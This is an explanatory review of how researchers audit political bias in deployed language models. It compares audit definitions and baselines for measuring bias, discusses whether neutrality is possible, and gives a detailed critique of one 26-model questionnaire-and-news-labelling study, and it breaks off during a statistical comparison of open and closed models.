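# Sociotechnical audits of political bias in deployed language models: method, evidence and limits

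## What a sociotechnical audit of political bias is

A language model is a computer system that produces text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. An audit of political bias checks whether a model leans towards one political side, and is usually done by people outside the company that made it. Some auditors give the model a political questionnaire and see where its answers place it politically. Others give it a practical task, such as judging the slant of news articles, and look for political bias in the results. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) did both with the same 26 models, and at first called their study a "sociotechnical audit". Other researchers had coined that term in 2023 for a different kind of audit, one that tests a technical system together with the people who use it.

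Political bias in language models matters more as more people use them. Claude alone had a reported 18.9 million monthly active users in early 2026 (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*). Developers also build language models into search, recommendation and content moderation, where readers may not know that a model selected or summarised what they see. A political lean too slight for any one reader to notice could reach millions. Asking a model about its politics may not reveal that lean. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which covers 11 leading models and four behavioural tasks, found that what models report about themselves matches what they do for some kinds of behaviour but not others.

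### The model and the tests

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater can prefer an answer that is no use to the person who needed it. Raters' political preferences could also enter a model through these comparisons. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish their training data or the details of their post-training.

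Most people use a language model through a finished product, such as the ChatGPT website, where the company may add its own standing instructions, filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Programmers can instead use a programming interface (an API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive the reply with fewer additions. Auditors tend to prefer the API because they can send thousands of requests under the same settings. Sakhawat and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, to keep differences between deployments small. This makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use. Assistants increasingly retain a user's name, background and past conversations, as Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues note in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), but a fresh API request includes none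 of this information.

An inventory is a fixed political questionnaire with a scoring rule that converts the answers into positions on one or more axes. The best-known one, the Political Compass, has 62 propositions, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, with no neutral option. The result is a point on a plane with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). A model's answers to such statements are its self-report. Psychologists use that term for people's answers about themselves on questionnaires, and applying it to a model leaves open whether the model has views.

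A behavioural task gives the model work to do instead of asking for its opinion. In news labelling, for example, the model receives an article and returns a number from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), and the auditor subtracts a reference label from that number. If the reference label is 0 and the model returns −1, the error is −1, which means the model placed the article one step further left than the reference. Another option is a situational judgment test, which describes a situation and asks for a response to it. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, Google Research, 2026) adapts established questionnaires for people into tests of this kind.

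### Algorithm audits

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit method to the social sciences, where researchers have for decades run experiments to measure discrimination in housing and employment. In a typical design, researchers send out two job applications that match in everything except a name that suggests the applicant's race, then count the replies to each.

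An algorithm audit applies the same logic to software. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) defines it as changing the inputs to an algorithmic system, observing the outputs, and inferring the system's properties from the pattern. Auditors do not need to see the system's inner workings. One of the paper's examples is AdFisher, a 2015 tool that tested Google's advertising with invented accounts. Accounts registered as male received more advertisements for high-paying jobs. All the accounts behaved identically, so browsing habits could not explain the difference.

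*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" for assessments in which the auditor gets some non-public access to an AI company. Vadlamani and colleagues rank auditors by their level of access. A company's own teams have full ("white-box") access, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers and users have "black-box" access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Most academic audits of political bias are black-box.

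*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Varying inputs and reading outputs is therefore not enough to make a test an audit. Auditors must be separate from the engineers who built the system, though a sufficiently separate team inside the same company can qualify. Accountability is the harder requirement. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, stresses that an audit does not end with the performance analysis, because someone must be obliged to act on the result or face consequences. Otherwise, a bad audit can do harm by giving a system credibility it does not deserve. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms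 and others, and found that only some AI audits lead to the intended accountability.

### Adding the users

Lam and colleagues accept all this but object that an algorithm audit establishes only what a system sends out. It cannot establish how people interpret what they receive, whether they change their beliefs or habits because of it, or how the system then responds to the changed habits. They therefore propose the sociotechnical audit, which combines an ordinary algorithm audit with a user audit. In the user audit, researchers vary what reaches the user and measure the effect on that person. Lam and colleagues do not claim that their study is the first of its kind. An earlier team, for example, had audited search results for gender and racial bias and then run experiments that showed people different results.

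Their case study concerned targeted advertising. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements on every site they visited. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week the researchers only observed. In the second they paired participants at random and swapped all their advertisements, so that each person saw the ones targeted at their partner. The researchers surveyed participants after each week.

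Targeting worked moderately well. Average interest in the advertisements fell from 3.89 on a seven-point scale, just below neutral, to 2.74 after the swap. But people also seemed to get used to the stranger's advertisements. Interest in them was about 17% higher at the end of the swap week than just before it, while interest in participants' own advertisements fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues conclude that some of targeting's apparent effect may come from familiarity through repeated exposure.

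That second finding is weaker than the first. In the statistical model comparing the two weeks across all advertisements, the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised an advertisement. The evidence for a rise in interest comes from follow-up comparisons. The extension also covered only desktop browsers, so participants kept seeing their usual advertisements on their phones, which Lam and colleagues think made them underestimate the adjustment. Still, studying the first week alone could not have shown whether people adjust, because nothing had changed yet.

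Auditors have good reasons to leave users out. They can control invented accounts more tightly than real people, and recruiting and paying participants is expensive. Some experiments with users would also be unethical. Journalists who audited a risk score used in bail and sentencing, for example, could not ethically have asked judges to rule on real defendants using different algorithms. An audit without users is still legitimate, but it supports claims only about the system.

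### One term, two meanings

In the first version of their paper, submitted on 8 January 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues called their work a sociotechnical audit. They vary the model and the prompt wording and record questionnaire scores and news labels. The design includes no users, so by Lam and colleagues' definition it is an algorithm audit. "Sociotechnical" seems to have meant something looser here, roughly that the measurements concern a social matter or go beyond one technical score. The revised version of 17 March 2026 drops the word from the abstract, which now introduces the study with "We audit".

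Other teams also use the term loosely. Vadlamani and colleagues use "socio-technical specifications" to mean audit criteria that draw on law and social norms. Even studies that focus on users may not test any. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that most bias research leaves out the user because it examines how models describe or rank third parties. They propose holding a request constant and changing the signals about who is asking. In their case study, they vary the Chilean first and last names in requests to three models. This measures how a model treats different users, but no actual person reads the answers. Ojewale and colleagues studied 26 students who used ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks and reported how their conversations went. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet participants failed at their task in 23.1% of cases, a gap the researchers could not have seen from the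 transcripts alone. But they did not change what the students saw, so this was not a user audit in the strict sense either.

| Study | What the researchers vary | What they record | People taking part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lam and colleagues | the advertisements each person receives | advertisements, and people's ratings, views and clicks | 244 |
| Ojewale and colleagues | nothing | conversations and users' own verdicts on them | 26 |
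| Abeliuk and colleagues | signals about the user inside the request | the model's answers | none |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | the model and the wording of the prompt | questionnaire scores and news labels | none |

Only the study in the first row has both halves of a sociotechnical audit as Lam and colleagues define it. From here on, *combined audit* means a study like the one in the last row, which measures both self-report and performance on a behavioural task in the same models. To make a combined audit sociotechnical in the original sense, researchers would also have to study people, for instance by giving them answers with different slants and measuring what they come to believe.

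### Audits and benchmarks

Combined audits also resemble benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a research community typically chooses a benchmark as a shared way to compare models, usually by a single number.

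A benchmark compares how well models do on some phenomenon, and any model can be entered. An audit checks whether a particular system meets a particular expectation. An auditor can therefore adapt the test to the system, whereas a benchmark that changed from model to model would no longer allow comparison. A fixed public test is also easier to game. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel engines to pass emissions tests.

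Timing is a less reliable way to tell audits from benchmarks. Vadlamani and colleagues associate benchmarks with the period before release and call for audits of systems already in use, but Birhane and colleagues allow for audits before, during and after deployment. A paper's label does not always help either. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues present *GermanPartiesQA* as a benchmark for political alignment and sycophancy (tailoring answers to what the user seems to want to hear), but they test commercial systems that an auditor might well have chosen.

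Whatever a study is called, its score has to measure what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half (53.4%) came with any evidence of this, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. While a weak benchmark produces a ranking that means little, a weak audit may wrongly accuse a company or wrongly clear it.

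The 26-model study is a borderline case under the definition by Birhane and colleagues. The researchers are independent and name their targets, but they do not state how a model ought to score. They treat their news labels as a point of comparison rather than as the truth, and they warn against reading the results as a judgement on which models are desirable. They suggest a "longitudinal auditing benchmark" as a next step.

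The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why that omission can matter. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because it more often wrongly marked them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides relied on the same underlying data but reached opposite conclusions because they expected different things of a fair tool. Similarly, an auditor who reports that a model leans left has to state the baseline used for comparison.

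## Which reference point bias is measured against

A bias score measures distance from a reference point. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard, according to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The standard for a fair coin is that it comes up heads half the time, but political bias has no standard that everyone accepts. Auditors use at least six: the zero point of an inventory, the opinions of a population, the positions of parties in a legislature, labels from experts or groups of raters, equal treatment of mirror-image requests, and the perceptions of users. The same answers can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

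### The zero point of an inventory

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, give an explicit formula. They sort political statements into left-wing and right-wing and record whether a model agrees, disagrees or stays neutral. For each side, they subtract the share of disagreements from the share of agreements. The score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, so it runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 80% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, and agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. The two figures are 0.7 and −0.4, and the score is (−0.4 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.55.

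Zero on this scale means only that the two figures are equal. A model that agrees with every statement scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Faulborn and colleagues accept that result because they think a model that argues for both sides has no stable ideology to call biased. But a model that answers at random also scores about zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) treats a small score as a weak signal instead of proof of neutrality, because under its test design a model that picks answers by their format and ignores what the statement says also scores about zero. The centre of an inventory also depends on which statements its writers chose.

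### Populations and parties

A population is a more concrete standard. The auditor compares a model's answers with survey responses, and measured bias is zero when they match, either on average or in the share of each answer. The result depends on whom the survey covers. In Sweden, 95% of adults say abortion should be legal in all or most cases, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* (2024), so a model that expresses this view agrees with most adults there. In the United States, 94% of liberals hold this view but only 30% of conservatives do, and Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, classify it as the liberal side of the issue.

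Even within the United States, whether a view counts as biased can depend on the reference point. *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll in which 60% of Americans favoured legal abortion, including 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. An auditor will call that view left-wing if the test is which party's supporters mostly hold it, but not unusual if the test is what most Americans think.

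Legislatures offer a finer scale, because parties take recorded positions on many questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses party votes on 2,701 motions in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain to place models and parties on one map. Zero bias on such a scale could mean that a model sits at the members' average position, or that it agrees equally often with the left and the right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) measures distance from the average member by comparing the answers of 66 models to a Swiss voter questionnaire with those of 184 National Council members. All the models clustered to the left of the members' average.

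Barmettler also asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok voted No on 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive choice and on 94% of those where Yes was the conservative choice. It treated left and right almost equally by rejecting nearly every change, so an even score can mislead. Measured against the popular vote instead, Grok matched the outcome only 60.4% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched it 97.9% of the time.

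Party votes can also mislead because parliaments bundle questions together. In November 2026 the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, voted 292 to 51 to write the right to abortion into the constitution, as the Bosnian news site Dnevnik.ba reported in *Švedska pravo na pobačaj zaštitila ustavom* (2026). The same package allows laws that strip some dual nationals of their Swedish citizenship, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026) records that the Left and Green parties objected in committee, partly because of the citizenship provision. An auditor who filed the package under "abortion" would count those objections as left-wing opposition to abortion rights.

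### Labels and written standards

In tasks such as news labelling, the reference labels may come from experts or from an average over many raters. News studies often use one label for a whole outlet. An average error of zero can mean that the model agrees with the labels or that its errors cancel out. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models classify articles as left, centre or right, and compared errors in each direction. Every model tended to label articles about elections too far to the right. On race and racism, every model except GPT tended to label them too far to the left, and on abortion the errors had no significant direction. Averaging over topics could hide much of this variation.

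Open-ended answers have no single correct label, so some researchers ask experts for rules instead. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts built a flowchart that sorts requests by type, applies the editorial rules for that type, and ends in a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality". *NewsBench* (2026) uses similar rules and, when an answer fails, assesses which way it leans from signs such as omissions and accepted premises. Both papers state that other definitions of neutrality may be as good or better.

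A measurement of bias depends partly on where its rules come from. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares an AI-written encyclopedia with Wikipedia using eight criteria adapted from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, such as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion. It uses these criteria because Grokipedia offers no alternative, but this still means judging both encyclopedias by Wikipedia's standards. A scale with two example texts has a similar weakness. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a score of 3 out of 5 means that a response is balanced between a left-wing and a right-wing text. If the right-wing text were more extreme, the same response would be rated further left.

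### Mirror-image requests

An auditor can avoid choosing a political centre by sending two requests that differ only in which side they concern. A bias score of zero then means that the model handles both the same way. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applied this method to countries in conflict, testing seven models on 5,600 pairs of prompts about legally equivalent actions. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because it refused a request or rejected its premise for one country but not the other.

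The method fails when two requests look alike but the evidence behind them differs. Suppose an auditor asks for one essay arguing that humans are causing climate change and another arguing that they are not. A model that writes the first plainly and adds corrections to the second has treated the requests unequally, but it has also followed the evidence. Fairness requires equal treatment only for cases that are alike in the relevant respects. The review of Kelly's book illustrates this with a judge, who is not biased for convicting only the defendants against whom the evidence is overwhelming.

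Matching public opinion works even worse for questions of fact. If three in ten people denied that humans cause climate change, a model matched to them would deny it in three of every ten replies. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. They admit that the two kinds of question aren't fully separate, because people's values also affect which sources they trust.

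### What users perceive

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval. People on each side of an issue rate the responses, and the researchers discard any response if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, which they call the point of maximum equal approval. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 issues, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary responses averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. When the researchers asked it for a short paragraph from each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68.

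The first step of the definition matters because a gap of zero can mean that both sides are equally unimpressed. Grok's ordinary responses scored 0.61 and 0.60 with the two sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another response did better. Grok was also more popular among liberals on abortion and among conservatives on deportation, differences that the average doesn't show. Perception is an imperfect measure too, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

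### A model that refuses

A model that declines every political question scores zero for bias on mirror-image requests, but its score on an inventory depends on how the auditor handles missing answers. Barmettler replaced unreadable answers with the midpoint of the scale, which would have given a model that always refuses a midpoint score on every question. To prevent this, he excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questionnaire, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may show no slant and still fail their test, because it leaves both sides dissatisfied.

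Real models also seldom refuse so consistently. On the Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98% of the short German versions but only 13% when it received the full text. A model that refused mainly one side's requests would be obviously biased, and *NewsBench* counts selective refusal as a sign of political lean. Auditors can distinguish these cases by reporting how often a model refuses, and whose requests, separately from its score.

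### Position, treatment and error

The meaning of "bias" also depends on the reference point. It can mean that a model holds a political position, that it treats the sides unequally, or that its errors favour one side. For example, an auditor could test three versions of a model on a proposal to raise the minimum wage.

| Version | Asked for its own view | Asked for a speech for each side | Asked to check 200 factual claims |
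| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | supports the rise | writes two equally good speeches | makes 10 errors, 5 helping each side |
| B | gives no view | writes a full speech in favour and three sentences against | makes 10 errors, 5 helping each side |
| C | gives no view | writes two equally good speeches | makes 10 errors, 9 helping supporters |

Version A only takes a position, and version B only treats the sides unequally. Version C need not treat the sides unequally, though it may look as if it does. Suppose it accepts any claim that comes with an official-looking statistic, whoever makes the claim. If supporters of the rise use more false statistics of this kind, most of its errors will help them, even though swapping the names on the claims would not change which ones it accepts.

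A regular pattern of errors is not enough for bias in this last sense. The reviewer of Kelly's book imagines a basketball referee who always misjudges a certain kind of collision, equally often against both teams. By Kelly's definition the referee is biased, because the calls depart systematically from the rules. The reviewer thinks the referee is merely incompetent, and that view seems better suited to political bias.

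In real models, too, position can be a poor guide to treatment. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had models write essays on the Political Compass propositions, first without a role and then in the role of people with extreme views. GPT-5-mini's default position was far to the left and strongly libertarian, but the views it would express covered 62.5% of the compass. DeepSeek-R1's default position was near the centre, but the views it would express covered only 1.3%. An audit of default positions alone would have made DeepSeek-R1 look more even-handed. The 26-model study by Sakhawat and colleagues pairs an inventory with news labelling. This kind of audit measures position and error but could miss a model like version B.

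### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, because any response to a political topic takes some position. They reason that even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. This is true, but a model can favour tolerance and still be even-handed between two parties that both accept it, and Fisher and colleagues grant that some forms of neutrality may be possible on those terms.

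They add that the middle of the spectrum is not neutral either, because moderate views are also a political position. The philosopher Noriaki Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), gives a numerical version of this argument. Suppose one person wants the state to supply −4 units of some good and another wants 6. A supply of 1 is equally far from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1, that supply favours the third person, and no number is equally far from all three. With millions of people, an exactly neutral point almost certainly does not exist.

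They argue that doing nothing is not neutral either, because it favours the stronger side. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which a father stays out of a quarrel between two children and the older, stronger one wins. But Iwasa, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, uses the example to show that the father can be neutral and still unfair. On this reading, it is more an argument against wanting neutrality than against the possibility of neutrality.

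The next premise, that nobody can verify neutrality because an action's consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden, applies to some kinds of neutrality more than others. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible. An auditor who compares a model's responses to mirror-image requests is checking something closer to neutrality of procedure, which doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions or the effect on voters.

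Fisher and colleagues also give technical reasons. Training data and human raters carry biases, and because output varies by chance, a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) links the left lean of aligned models to differences in values and thinking styles between left and right. These claims concern how developers build models, so a change of method could weaken them.

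Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, but that approximations are still worth having and comparing. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight techniques, including refusal, presenting all reasonable views, labelling biased answers, and having many models with different slants. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusal is safe and clear but unhelpful, while presenting every view can overload the reader or lend weight to poor arguments.

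The researchers then checked which techniques four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side in about 21%. The researchers had decided beforehand which technique suited each kind of question. They wanted direct answers to questions about universal human rights, for instance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of them.

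Raz's view supports this reply only in part. According to Iwasa, Raz held that neutrality cannot even be approximated, because whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, and there are always rival baselines with no rational ground for choosing between them. His view is compatible with the reply if degrees of neutrality exist only relative to a baseline. Iwasa's example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A supply of 1,000 units would be, in proportion, almost equally far from all three people, but useless to each of them. Stray and colleagues would discard such an option at the first step, because other options please everyone more. By their standard, GPT-5.4's two-sided responses are closer to neutral than its ordinary ones, with an average gap of 0.01 instead of 0.12. An auditor who measured from the average member of a parliament could rank the same responses the other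 way round, and neither ranking would show that the other was wrong.

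## How a combined audit of questionnaires and tasks is built

The 26-model audit by Sakhawat and colleagues uses two of these reference points. It compares questionnaire scores with the zero point of an inventory, and news labels with published ratings of news outlets. The researchers run the two parts separately, then check whether a model's questionnaire score predicts its errors on the labelling task.

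### The models and the questionnaires

The models come from 14 developers. Eight are from OpenAI, four from Meta and three from Google. The paper lists 13 as closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a company's service, and 13 as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. None is newer than August 2025.

The researchers sent all requests through OpenRouter at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at 0.7 its answer to the same statement can vary between runs. The researchers therefore gave each questionnaire to every model ten times, clearing the conversation between runs so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

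The audit used three online tests. The Political Compass has 62 propositions. SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes: economic left to right, liberty to authority, and conservative to progressive. The audit included it because it separates cultural attitudes from attitudes to state power, which the Compass combines on its social axis. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes, each scored from 0 to 100: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Running all three tests ten times on each of 26 models produced 780 completed questionnaires and 46,280 individual answers.

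Using three inventories helps most if they do not share the same flaws, but these three share some questions, which accounts for some of the agreement between their results. The Compass and 8Values both include "All authority should be questioned" word for word, and "The freer the market, the freer the people" in nearly identical form. The Compass and SapplyValues both ask whether land should be a commodity and whether a person can be moral without religion.

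### From one statement to a pair of coordinates

Take GPT-4o and the eighteenth proposition of the Compass, "The rich are too highly taxed". The audit's software first sends GPT-4o a standing instruction. It describes a standardised test for academic research and asks for one of the Compass's four answers as a code: "sd", "d", "a" or "sa", from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Then comes the proposition. Suppose GPT-4o returns "sd". (The paper prints totals and not single answers, so this reply is only an illustration.)

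The software translates the code into the matching option on the Political Compass website. Once it has answers to all 62 propositions, it submits them, and the site applies its own scoring rule and returns two numbers between −10 and +10, which completes one run. GPT-4o's average position over ten runs is −2.81 on the economic axis and −4.90 on the social axis, which is moderately left and clearly libertarian. The runs varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on each axis.

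GPT-4o's other scores were obtained in the same way. On SapplyValues, it scores −2.93 on the economic axis, 4.97 towards the progressive end of the cultural axis, and 0.17, practically zero, on the authority axis. On 8Values, it scores between 60 and 71 on all four axes, on the side of equality, globe, liberty and progress.

Leaving the scoring to the official sites avoids mistakes in copying their rules, but the Compass does not publish its rule. A reader therefore cannot work out how far GPT-4o's position would have moved if it had answered "d" instead of "sd", or which propositions affected its position most.

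In the first version of the paper, Sakhawat and colleagues write that the resulting coordinates are "mathematically identical" to those of a person who completes the same test. The arithmetic is the same, but the models received instructions that a person taking the test online does not. SapplyValues and 8Values both offer a neutral answer, and the audit's prompts told the models to use it only when a statement was ambiguous or impossible to judge. The researchers wanted to stop scores from bunching in the middle, which is reasonable because a questionnaire full of neutral answers reveals very little. But a model that would otherwise have stayed neutral had to agree or disagree, and the audit recorded a lean. These models' distance from the centre is therefore partly a result of the instruction.

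### Which prompt the models received

The Compass prompt in the first version also contains the sentence "This is NOT about your personal beliefs." It was likely added to prevent refusals, because many assistants answer political questions by saying they have no opinions. But it is an odd instruction in a test meant to measure the model's political position. A model that interpreted the sentence literally might give the answers of a typical person, or those the researchers seem to want, while another model might ignore it. The first version's prompts for the other two inventories do not include the sentence, so a difference between a model's Compass and SapplyValues scores could come from the prompt as well as from the test.

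The revised version prints different questionnaire prompts but reports the same statistics for the original runs. New runs at temperature 0.7 would be very unlikely to reproduce the old averages to three decimal places, so either one of the printed prompts is a paraphrase or the researchers replaced the text without repeating the runs. The code should show which wording the models received. The researchers promised in the first version to release it, and the revised version links to a GitHub repository described there as public.

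The exact wording would matter less if the audit had spread its runs over many wordings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* does this, averaging each model's result over 300 combinations of test settings. In the main part of the 26-model audit, all ten runs of a questionnaire use one template, so they capture chance variation in the answers but not variation due to wording. The revised version adds a follow-up in which seven models answer under ten wordings. It also compares two Llama models before and after post-training.

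### The news articles

For the second half, the researchers collected 1,063 English-language articles published between October and December 2025 from Ground News, a website that gathers news coverage and displays a political rating for each outlet. The rating is an average of scores from up to three organisations: AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. Each article is given its outlet's rating, regardless of topic.

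A model receives the headline and lead paragraph and returns a rating on the scale from −3 to +3. According to the description of this step, the model chooses among seven categories, such as "Lean Left" or "Center", but the prompt printed in the first version calls for a number and allows decimals. The average error can be calculated the same way in both cases, but with decimals, the percentage of correct labels depends on a rule for whether, for example, −0.5 counts as correct when the reference label is 0. The first version also describes a prompt that presents the model as an objective media analyst, but the printed prompt contains no such phrase.

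The revised version gives a total of 27,638 predictions (1,063 × 26), but the counts in the results table add up to 27,432. The missing 206 are presumably replies that the software could not read as a number, or requests that failed. One small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, accounts for 127 of them, and the loss is negligible for most of the others.

### Where the models landed

On the Compass, 25 of the 26 models have an average position in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Command R from the Canadian company Cohere, falls just inside the authoritarian-left quadrant.

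| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 | −7.79 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −6.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.62 | −5.51 |
| GPT-4o | −2.81 | −4.90 |
| Command R | −1.42 | +0.58 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | −5.81 |
| Average of all 26 | −3.69 | −4.32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (follow-up only) | +3.03 | −5.60 |

The share is 25/26, or 96.2%, but the abstract gives 96.3% and the paper's table of quadrants gives 96.296%, which matches 26/27. The researchers probably calculated the figure when their set had 27 models and did not update it. The main figure in the revised version still lists a model, Sonoma Dusk Alpha, that does not appear in the tables of scores. The error is too small to change any conclusion, but it suggests that some numbers in the paper describe different sets of models.

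A count of quadrants also discards most of the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both count as libertarian left, but they are six points apart on the economic axis. Command R's scores on the social axis vary enough between runs (a standard deviation of 0.78) that roughly one run in four would land on the libertarian side. A single test of each model could easily have put all 26 in the same quadrant.

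Whether Grok 4 falls on the left also depends on the test. It is slightly left of centre on the Compass, but on SapplyValues it scores 1.5 to the right, the only one of the 26 models to score right of centre. On 8Values it is just on the market side of the midpoint. Whether the models count as libertarian depends even more on the test. On the authority axis of SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 fall on the authoritarian side, most by less than two points.

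In the follow-up with seven models, six again scored in the libertarian left. Grok 4.1 Fast scored in the libertarian right, about three and a half points to the right of Grok 4 on the economic axis. The first version of the paper had reported no models in either right-hand quadrant. The general pattern still holds, but Grok 4.1 Fast shows that a developer can release a model that departs from it. The paper is inconsistent about two of the other models in the follow-up. Its main figure lists Mistral Large and Qwen 3.5 Flash, while its table of positions lists Mistral Medium and Qwen3 235B.

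Sakhawat and colleagues call the shared profile the "Silicon Valley Subject". They suggest that it comes from post-training, which rewards inclusive and non-judgmental language and discourages authoritarian reasoning. This is plausible, but their main design cannot test it because all 26 models had already gone through some kind of post-training. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a similar pattern, with the larger assistant models mainly in the libertarian left when they receive no role to play. It treats this as a tendency of models that engage reliably with the statements, not as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

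### Counting runs or counting models

On the progressive axis of SapplyValues, which runs from −10 to +10, closed models average 4.54 and open models 2.58. The paper compares 110 questionnaire runs from each group using a t-test, which divides the gap between the two averages by the uncertainty in that gap. This gives a t of about 12.5 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

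The calculation treats the 110 runs as independent observations, but they come from 11 models tested ten times each. Testing GPT-4o ten times makes the estimate of its score more precise but adds almost no information about closed models in general. The question is about kinds of models, so the unit of analysis should be the model.

The figure of 110 also doesn't fit, because 13 models in each group would give 130 runs. The table of averages for each model makes it possible to work out why. The published averages come out exactly if one leaves out Grok 4, MiniMax-01, Kimi K2 and LongCat Flash, counts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as closed, and counts Mistral Medium 3 as open. The paper lists gpt-oss-120b as open and Mistral Medium 3 as closed, though the text of its first version calls Mistral Medium open-weight, which may explain one of the switches. These choices matter because Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b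 are the two most progressive open models, and without them the open group looks less progressive than it is.

The comparison can be repeated with one average per model, first for the 22 models the paper used and then for all 26 under the paper's labels.

| What counts as one observation | Closed | Open | Closed average | Open average | t | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run, 22 models (as published) | 110 | 110 | 4.54 | 2.58 | 12.5 | below 10⁻²⁴ |
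| One model, same 22 | 11 | 11 | 4.54 | 2.58 | 4.1 | about 0.001 |
| One model, all 26 | 13 | 13 | 4.37 | 2.94 | 2.7 | about 0.01 |
| One developer, all 26 | 6 | 10 | 4.14 | 2.98 | 1.8 | about 0.09 |

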